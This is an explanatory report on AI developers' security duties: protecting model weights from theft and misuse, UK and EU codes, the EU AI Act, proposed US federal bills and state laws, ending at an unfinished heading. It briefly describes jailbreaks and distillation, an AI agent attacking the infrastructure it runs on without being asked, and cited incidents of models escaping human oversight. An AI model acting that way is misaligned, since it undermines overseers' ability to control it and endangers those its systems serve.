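# Security obligations for developers of AI models and their enforcement

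## What has to be secured, against whom, and what a duty can demand

Security obligations for developers of AI models are duties to protect the models from theft and to stop people from using them to do harm. Some are law, some are published company promises, and many are voluntary government guidance. They fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, though each law sets its own threshold. People who disagree about who should enforce the duties are often also thinking of different things to protect. A developer has several things worth attacking, and a measure that protects one may do nothing for another.

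### What there is to secure

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The computer runs the user's input through a first layer of weights, passes the result to the next layer, and continues until it has an output (Rescorla 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting the weights against data. Rescorla puts the cost of the initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas fine-tuning a finished model with some further training is relatively cheap. That difference makes the weights worth stealing, because anyone with a copy has what the developer paid for, and can run it on any suitable hardware and alter how it behaves.

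Some developers publish their model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which is called an open-weight release. Others keep the weights secret and offer a served model, which users reach only through a chat window or a programming interface (API) on machines that the provider controls. All of the most capable models were closed in this way when Rescorla wrote in July 2026. The provider of a served model can watch what users ask and cut them off, but it has no such control over stolen weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likens stolen weights to an open-weight release, potentially without any of the mitigations, held by people who face none of the legal or commercial pressures that give a company reason to be careful.

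The served model needs a different kind of protection, because the attacker may be a paying customer. Misuse means that a person, group or state uses a model to cause harm. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example that now worries governments most, the use of advanced models to find software vulnerabilities and automate attacks. As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, check accounts and monitor use. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. A customer can also copy part of the model's ability without taking the weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Rescorla rates safeguards on served models as modestly effective and thinks it impractical to prevent misuse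 by sophisticated users, who can always turn to an open model. On that view, effort should go into limiting the damage downstream.

Developers also have to secure their code, their training machines, and the test environments where staff try out unreleased models. An intruder there can tamper with a model before it ships. These systems also have to contain the models themselves, many of which now work as agents, meaning that they take actions through software tools as well as answering questions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes among its priorities the case of an AI system that attacks the infrastructure it runs on. The system could do this without anyone asking it to, so this is not misuse in the sense above, but the same security measures have to stop it.

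### Who attacks, and what they want

RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker it should stop, and most discussions similarly order attackers by resources. The attacker with the fewest resources is the hobbyist, who has free tools and spare time and wants to satisfy curiosity, impress other hobbyists, or have a model that does not refuse. Jailbreaking suits hobbyists because it takes little more than patience. Criminals want money. A model can help them with fraud, faked voices and break-ins, and stolen weights would let them work unobserved or give them something to sell or hold to ransom. For most criminals, though, using an open model would probably cost less than stealing one.

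Insiders may have no money, but they have access. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden faults in AI models, notes that an outsider must first get past a company's defences, while an insider starts with valid credentials and knows the systems. It cites former Tesla engineers, accused in 2019 of taking code for the company's Autopilot system to a Chinese firm, and a Google employee whom the US Justice Department charged with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. The alleged motive in both cases was a career. Both cases concern code and trade secrets, however, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. Thefts could still have gone undetected or undisclosed, because copying a file leaves the original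 in place and a company that discovers a copy may prefer not to announce it.

States have more money and patience than any other attacker, and they can use every other attacker's methods, including recruiting an employee or getting one of their own people hired. They may want to steal a rival's model to avoid the cost of training it, or to sabotage it. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, who ranked a national policy to deter state theft and sabotage as the most important item on the paper's agenda. The paper argues that companies face threats from states that none of them can handle alone. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and, as the paper discloses, stands to gain from several of the recommendations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also supports the point about states, observing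 that governments hold classified intelligence about attackers that developers cannot see.

### Secure by design, in software and in AI

When governments began writing guidance for AI, they already had a principle from ordinary software called "secure by design". Under it, the maker of a product, not its user, carries the main burden of making it secure from the start. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) developed the principle with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* sets out three principles for manufacturers in its fuller version of October 2023.

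The first principle is to take ownership of customers' security outcomes. CISA complains that makers ship products with weak settings and then issue a "hardening guide", a manual of protections for customers to switch on, which many never manage to do. It wants the protections on from the start at no extra charge, like seatbelts in a car, and it wants makers to remove whole classes of flaw instead of patching one instance at a time. It also asks makers to judge themselves by whether their customers suffer break-ins, not by how much they have spent. The second principle is "radical transparency and accountability", which includes complete public records of known vulnerabilities. The third is leadership from the top, because executives set a company's priorities. CISA bases these principles on the argument that a few manufacturers can fix a problem once, when millions of customers would otherwise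 each have to fix it. It concedes that development may cost more and that products will still have flaws. The scheme is voluntary, and more than 200 software makers have signed a pledge, according to CISA's *Secure by Design* page.

CISA applies the three principles to AI models too, with the caveat that some practices may need changing. The principles fit only partly, because ordinary software makers protect their customers, whereas a served model's customer may be the attacker and the victim may be someone who has never dealt with the developer. The argument about scale still holds, since one developer can act for millions. The market pressure is much weaker, because CISA relies on buyers to ask vendors hard questions and the target of a fraud is not a buyer.

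The British guidance avoids this difficulty by limiting its scope. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a consultation that began in May 2024, covered only cyber risks to AI and left the risks that stem from AI to other parts of government. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) followed on 31 January 2025, with 13 principles that range from staff training to the disposal of old models. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it is voluntary, so even the requirements apply only to those who adopt it. Its one sentence on weights is that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where the weights could be confidential. Other provisions call for limits on how fast outsiders can query a model, separate development environments in which staff have only the access they need, and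 systems that withstand attack.

The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives more detail through four cases, including a company that offers a large language model as a platform. That company should keep its weights in isolated storage, restrict access by role, log every access, and set alerts for unusual patterns. It should also cap queries at "X requests per minute per user", where the company chooses X. The guide marks query limits "not applicable" for an open-access model, since users can run the model without going through the developer.

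The British text has since become a European standard. ETSI, a European standards body, issued it as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a full standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the sentence on weights word for word, and gives national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the British technology trade association techUK expected the UK code to change to match. A standard of this kind is not binding until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it, and ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as support for the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act. Because the standard is a baseline for everyone, the same sentence covers a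 shop's fraud detector and a frontier model, and the protection it requires for each depends almost entirely on how the word "proportionate" is interpreted.

### The forms a duty can take

A duty can require "proportionate protections", but other wordings put the burden in quite different places. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer has legitimate access to the storage that holds the weights and plans to take a copy to a competitor.

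A lawmaker can prescribe the measure, with a rule that lists controls much like those in the British guide: isolated storage, access by role, logs, and an alert when somebody downloads an unusual volume. An inspector can check each one, and the company knows in advance what it has to do. But this engineer has the right role and passes the access check, so the only remaining safeguards are the log and the alert, which help only if someone acts on them in time. Lists also become outdated, and attackers can read them.

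The rule can instead specify a result and let the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require that no employee acting alone be able to remove the weights. The developer might then require two people to approve any transfer, or build hardware that never outputs the complete weights. To test whether the result holds, someone has to take the role of an engineer and try to remove them. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked specifications for such tests second in cost-effectiveness, though this is one of the recommendations that would bring business to Irregular. The rule also has to specify what kind of attacker the result must hold against. The UK code has developers ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but doesn't specify how strong an attack, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that a developer had failed.

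Under a duty of reasonable care, a court or regulator decides after the weights are stolen whether a careful developer in the same position would have done more. It can use voluntary guidance as a benchmark. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), for instance, tells developers to identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a developer without download alerts would have to explain why it ignored the British guide. The standard adapts as practice improves. But there are no confirmed thefts of weights from which to learn what care would have been enough, and a judgment does not recover the stolen copy.

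A disclosure duty requires less of the developer, which must publish how it guards against insiders and leave outsiders to draw their own conclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan, which promises access controls and internal compartments that will make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The promise applies only "if and when" the company sees evidence that its models have certain dangerous abilities. The plan scored 0% for measurable thresholds on containment. Under this wording, the company could still maintain that it had kept its word if the engineer succeeded.

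A duty to report incidents begins when the alert goes off. The law has to settle whether a blocked attempt counts, how soon the company must report it, and to whom. Reporting does not save the first developer's weights, but it may warn the next company approached by the engineer or whoever recruited the engineer. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked the sharing of incidents and threat information second in importance. A company that notices nothing has nothing to report, so the duty works poorly without another duty to keep logs. CISA's warning about vulnerability counts also applies to incident counts. A high number can be a sign that a company is looking diligently, and a regulator who holds it against the company will encourage companies to look less.

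Finally, the law can require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to make a go/no-go decision themselves at each major stage, and a licensing rule would give that decision to an outside authority. Requiring permission before release is early enough to address misuse by customers, who get access at release, but too late to address theft by the engineer, because the weights exist as soon as training ends and staff may use a model for some time before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes such internal models as high-value targets that also increase the harm a malicious insider can do. To cover this theft, a permit would have to be required before internal use or before training. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to assess risks before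 and during training "as appropriate", but they make that assessment themselves and don't need anyone's permission to continue.

Each of the main positions on enforcement relies on some of these forms of duty. Those who want a regulator favour prescribed measures and required results, backed by inspections. Others would let developers write their own security plans but require them to publish and follow them. People who see foreign states as the most important attackers would treat the leading developers more like defence sites, with vetted staff and government protection, while those who trust existing cybersecurity law and the courts rely mostly on reasonable care. Defenders of open-weight release object to any duty that only the provider of a served model could meet. Some of these disagreements are about principle, but much of the dispute is about facts: whether a company can keep its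 weights from a well-resourced state, whether safeguards stop a determined user, whether developers would pay for enough security without being compelled to, and whether anyone would detect a breach and be able to punish it.

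## The case for binding standards set by a regulator

Supporters of security standards set by a regulator argue that developers have too little reason to invest in security because much of the damage from a failure falls on others. In a hypothetical case, a developer could spend $50 million on controls that remove a 1% chance of a theft causing $20 billion of damage. The controls would prevent an expected $200 million of damage, four times their cost. But if the company would lose only $1 billion, in sales, legal costs and reputation, the controls are worth just $10 million to it, and it has a sound business reason not to adopt them. This gap between the value of security to society and its value to the developer arises wherever most of the victims are outsiders, such as a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack.

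The company also estimates the chance itself. If its staff put it at 0.1% rather than 1%, the controls appear to prevent only $20 million of damage on average and look wasteful even from society's point of view. Even if the staff are honest, they work for a firm that loses customers when a release slips, they choose the tests, and outsiders usually cannot repeat them. Representative Sara Jacobs says that "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, draws the same lesson from social media, where Congress left the companies to regulate themselves.

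The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in a letter asking Senate leaders for government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). Their more persuasive argument is that lawmakers and the public cannot tell whether a company follows good practice or even keeps its own commitments. They also treat experience as proof that companies are unfit to write their own rules, but the recent incidents they mention are mostly models escaping human oversight, which could happen to a company that had estimated its risks honestly.

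Competition is a reason for binding standards even if every developer is careful and honest. If one developer holds back a model for three months while it rebuilds the storage for its weights, and a rival does not, the rival gains three months of sales. Both might prefer a world in which both took the time. Unlike a promise by either one, a rule that binds both achieves this. This may partly explain why the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation, as Schiff notes with approval. However, a developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction still gains an advantage by cutting corners, so lawmakers need some leverage over foreign companies, which is usually access to the market.

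### The precedent in software

The American "secure by design" principles for software makers are voluntary, but the European Union has already made much of the same advice a legal condition of selling a product in Europe. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from door locks to operating systems. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, ship it with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and then supply security updates for at least five years in most cases.

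For most products, the manufacturer checks its own compliance and then applies the CE mark. The Act lists more sensitive products, such as firewalls and password managers, that face stricter checks and may need assessment by an outside body. National authorities can order a manufacturer to fix a product, withdraw it from sale or recall it. They can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the essential requirements.

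The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act came first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Most of the other duties apply only from 11 December 2027, so it is too early to know whether the law has made software safer. As a precedent, it shows only that a legislature can make "secure by default" an enforceable requirement without prescribing a particular technology, and leave the detail to technical standards.

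It would not be adequate for frontier models. A served model is mostly a service, not a product in the Act's sense. The Act is also designed to keep attackers out of the customer's equipment, so it does little when the customer is the attacker or when the target is a file on the developer's own machines. The EU relies on its AI Act for those cases.

### What the EU requires of the largest models

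The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All such providers have documentation and copyright duties, but the security duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

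Article 55 then imposes four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. And it must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is as open to interpretation as "proportionate" is in the British code, but a regulator with legal powers now decides what it means.

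The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. A provider may use it to demonstrate compliance until European standards are ready. Under its Safety and Security chapter, the developer first writes a framework that sets out how it will identify risks, what level of risk it will accept, and what it will do if risks exceed that level. The developer also gives the AI Office a report on each model's risks and the measures against them.

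To guard against theft, the chapter requires a "security goal" that specifies which attackers the developer's protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, and must take account of the model's current and likely future capabilities. This partly fills a gap in the British code, which does not specify how strong an attack developers must withstand. Earlier drafts of the Code made RAND's SL3 the minimum. The final text names no RAND level, but the two kinds of attacker it does name, non-state outsiders and insiders, are close to RAND's description of SL3. A developer has to plan against a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack. Given how the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked the threat from states, a frontier developer would have trouble explaining why it did not expect such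 an attack.

An appendix then lists controls, each tied to an objective. In the case of the engineer who plans to take a copy of the weights to a competitor, the company would have checked the engineer's background before granting access. It would also keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the stored copies, give access only to named people and approved software, and review those permissions at least every six months. It should harden the software staff use to work with the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave, so that even somebody with the right role cannot quickly copy the whole file. A developer may replace a listed control with another that meets the same objective. An inspector can ask about either the control or the objective.

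The developer is to have its security examined through independent reviews and by outside red teams, who act as attackers against its networks and buildings. Qualified outside evaluators should also test the model itself for dangerous abilities, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible because there are few evaluators, but a developer that hasn't searched hard could also use it.

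The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". After becoming aware of an incident, a developer has five days to make a first report if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and two days if a model has been involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and most of the large Western developers signed. The list that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. Unlike a company that declines to join a voluntary pledge, a company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55, and must show the AI Office some other adequate way of doing so.

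The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, it can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do this. It can then require the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Obstruction can bring the same fine as a breach, so a provider has little to gain by withholding a damaging document.

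The EU lets a provider place a model on the market after its own assessment, without prior permission, though the AI Office may intervene afterwards. The Act also does little about a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, because its obligations are tied to placing models on the market. The Code's security measures are meant to apply over a model's whole life, which helps with any model the company eventually means to sell in Europe, but a developer that kept its best system permanently in-house could stay largely outside the rules.

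### The American bills

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but by early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place.

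| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |

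The date for MONITOR comes from Schiff's press release and the date for the SAFE draft from Beyer's, both carried by the Targeted News Service. None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then must be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to examine in detail because an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describes at length how it would work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led that version with Trahan in July. He is not a sponsor of the revision, which may have changed some of the details that follow.

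The July bill would sort developers of frontier models by size. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A "large" frontier developer has taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Every large developer would have to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it had done so. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The framework would have to cover cybersecurity that protects nonpublic weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for every part of the framework, including this one. These requirements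 would govern the content of a company's plan but would not set a safety standard for the model.

Very large developers would face a second check by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving help with a biological weapon. Weighing benefits against risk is a standard cost-benefit test, but it is in tension with the argument about outsiders, since a model could pass because it greatly benefits its customers, even if the people exposed to the risk gain little.

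The bill covers theft better in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any removal of them, whether or not harm follows. For reporting purposes, a break-in that reached the weights would therefore count even if the intruder took nothing, but an attempt blocked before that point would not.

The July bill confines the power to stop a model to emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer under an emergency order could ask for a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. At the maximum rate, penalties for a single continuing violation would reach the €600 million of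 the European example in about two months. An emergency order would require an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". Any material risk from a model already in use is arguably present, so the scope of the power would depend heavily on how the hearing officers and judges read those words.

MONITOR goes further and normally requires approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that its framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders did not know even which models it covered. This is a reason to prefer a statute to an informal arrangement, whatever one thinks of licensing. A company refused a licence under a published law can at least identify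 the test it failed and challenge the refusal in court.

Of the three, SAFE gives the government the largest direct role. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, which closes the gap that the European law leaves for systems kept in-house. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. That power goes well beyond security, and the bill may lose supporters who would accept inspectors checking the security of model weights.

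The sponsors quickly changed their position on state law. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new obligations on catastrophic risk. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a separate Senate draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. By December all three bills had dropped these limits on states, and Jacobs was calling the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". This is enough for the argument about a common floor, because states can only add to it, but developers that want a single national rulebook will still object.

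### What the developers propose

OpenAI has supported binding rules on and off for some time. In 2023 it openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its June 2026 blueprint asked for less. Evaluation by CAISI would be mandatory but could not block a release, and legal liability for severe harm would back the other duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the blueprint. The evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint also states the liability principle in a single line, without turning it into a standard that a court could apply. The first criticism applies to every proposal that relies on government testers, and most of all to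 SAFE.

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed dividing duties among developers, inference providers (companies that run a model on their servers for others), deployers (companies that build products on top of it) and users. There is a good argument for this, because each party controls something different. Only the developer can protect the weights during training. An inference provider may hold a second copy of them and is often the first to see a suspicious pattern of queries. A deployer knows what its product is for, so it can recognise unrelated requests. Article 55 puts its duties on the model's provider alone, which could prove too narrow if the weights are stolen from a cloud partner's machines. The danger of dividing duties is that each party relies on the next. If the developer leaves monitoring to the inference provider, and the inference provider assumes that the deployer has checked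 its customers, a determined criminal may get past all of them. A regulator would therefore have to make one party responsible for each safeguard.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) said it would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish findings, submit to independent evaluation and "maintain a robust security program". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. The leading companies, then, largely accept that the law should impose duties on them, but they resist giving anyone else the final decision on release. Supporters of public standards consider that decision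 the most important because it is where the company's interest and the public's differ most.

Established developers may support regulation because it keeps rivals out, since a licence or a yearly audit costs a large company little but a newcomer a lot. The FRONTIER Act addresses this concern with spending thresholds that exempt start-ups below $1 billion from its main duties. The drawback is that these thresholds may not catch the right companies.

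### Rules that age, thresholds that miss, and long waits

Opponents of detailed standards argue that such standards will be out of date before they take effect. A rule on encryption or access control probably ages slowly, since model weights are a file and much of what protects files is well understood, but a rule about which tests show that a model is safe could be obsolete within months. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work" and recommends a competitive market of accountable verifiers instead of perfect rules. The July FRONTIER Act follows this approach. The Under Secretary would review the requirements for frameworks at least once a year, and a verifier would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete.

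In a market of verifiers, a developer has reason to choose a lenient one. The July bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. But catastrophes are rare, which weakens this incentive, since a lenient verifier might do good business for years before one exposed it. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent. That seems the better arrangement for so few companies, provided the government can hire people good enough to find what the developers missed. The European approach of fixing an objective and letting the controls change is another way to keep a rule current, and it works with either kind of assessor.

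The objection to thresholds is stronger. Training compute is easy to measure and is known before anyone has tested the model, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. As methods improve, later models reach the same ability with fewer operations, and distillation can pass on ability with a fraction of the original compute. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some capable models and catch others that have fallen far behind the frontier. To correct these errors, the EU lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself, and lets providers of models above it argue for an exception. The Code also releases a developer from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since there would be little point in guarding it.

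The July FRONTIER Act handles this less well. It requires the Under Secretary to consider efficiency gains when setting the thresholds, but it only permits raising them. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they allow a dangerous model to be trained with less compute. The Act also requires a company to meet both financial tests to count as large. A well-funded laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but had not yet sold anything would therefore be exempt from the duty to publish and follow a framework, although its weights might be as valuable to a thief as anyone's. An amendment could fix this by making either test sufficient, or by adding a power to designate companies, similar to the power that exists in Europe.

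Binding standards are also slow to take effect. Hashim and colleagues call time the biggest problem with SAFE, since most of its measures would begin 18 months after enactment. A law signed in January 2027 would have its main effect in July 2028. Europe has been no quicker. The Commission's powers over these models began two years after the AI Act entered into force, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because an agency has to recruit evaluators and write rules, and companies have to rebuild systems they designed for speed.

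Supporters of regulation have two reasonable replies. The first is that a law's parts can start at different times. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model start almost at once, and the Cyber Resilience Act brought in reporting 15 months before most other duties. The second is that a known date can change behaviour before it arrives. The large developers signed the European Code a year before anyone could fine them under it. Neither reply does much to address theft, though. An emergency order can take a dangerous model off the market, but it has no effect on a stolen copy, so until the standards apply, the developer's own choices are the only protection for the weights.

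## The case for published security plans that bind the developer

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. None of the three states specifies how secure a model must be, so each company chooses its own security measures, but it breaks the law if it fails to carry out the ones it publishes.

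Suppose the engineer who wants to take the weights to a competitor works for a company whose published plan requires two people to approve any transfer. To save time, managers stop asking for the second approval. California's attorney general could sue over that lapse even if the engineer never took the weights. But if the plan had said only that the company restricts access to authorised staff, the attorney general would have no grounds to sue, because the engineer is authorised.

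### From required safeguards to required disclosure

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises the bill's requirements. Developers would have needed to have cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the model down completely, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm in place before training began. The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and created a state board to issue guidance. A developer whose model caused harm could have had to pay up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

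Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence. He commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

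SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, follows many of the group's recommendations. Late amendments narrowed it and removed much of the verification, so it relies more on trusting developers. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, and the committee also describes the changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

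### What the three statutes require

The other two states copied most of California's wording. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

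The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The AGORA text is an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a plan | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
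| What the plan must say about weights | How the developer "approaches" securing them | "In detail", how it "handles" securing them | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the plan and audit |

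All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and count the revenue of affiliated companies toward the revenue threshold. Developers must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

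All three plans must cover the security of "unreleased model weights" against theft by insiders and outsiders. That should include the weights of a served model, because the company releases access to the model but not its weights. From January 2028, the Illinois act requires the developer to describe its security practices and follow that description. This is a weaker and later requirement than Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, which says the act requires safeguards for weights from January 2027.

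The reporting duty is even weaker on theft. In all three states, unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If the engineer walks out with a complete copy, the company does not have to tell the state. If someone later uses the copy to hurt people, the company has to report only once it has connected the injury to the theft, which could be very difficult. Under the European Code, by contrast, a developer must report the theft itself within five days.

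The laws have a similar gap for misuse. The plans they require must address "catastrophic risk", defined with the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the July FRONTIER Act. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon qualifies, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang uses a served model to break into hospitals and directs each step itself, the attack falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. A developer could therefore comply fully with all three laws without a plan for this kind of attack.

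### Why let the developer write the plan

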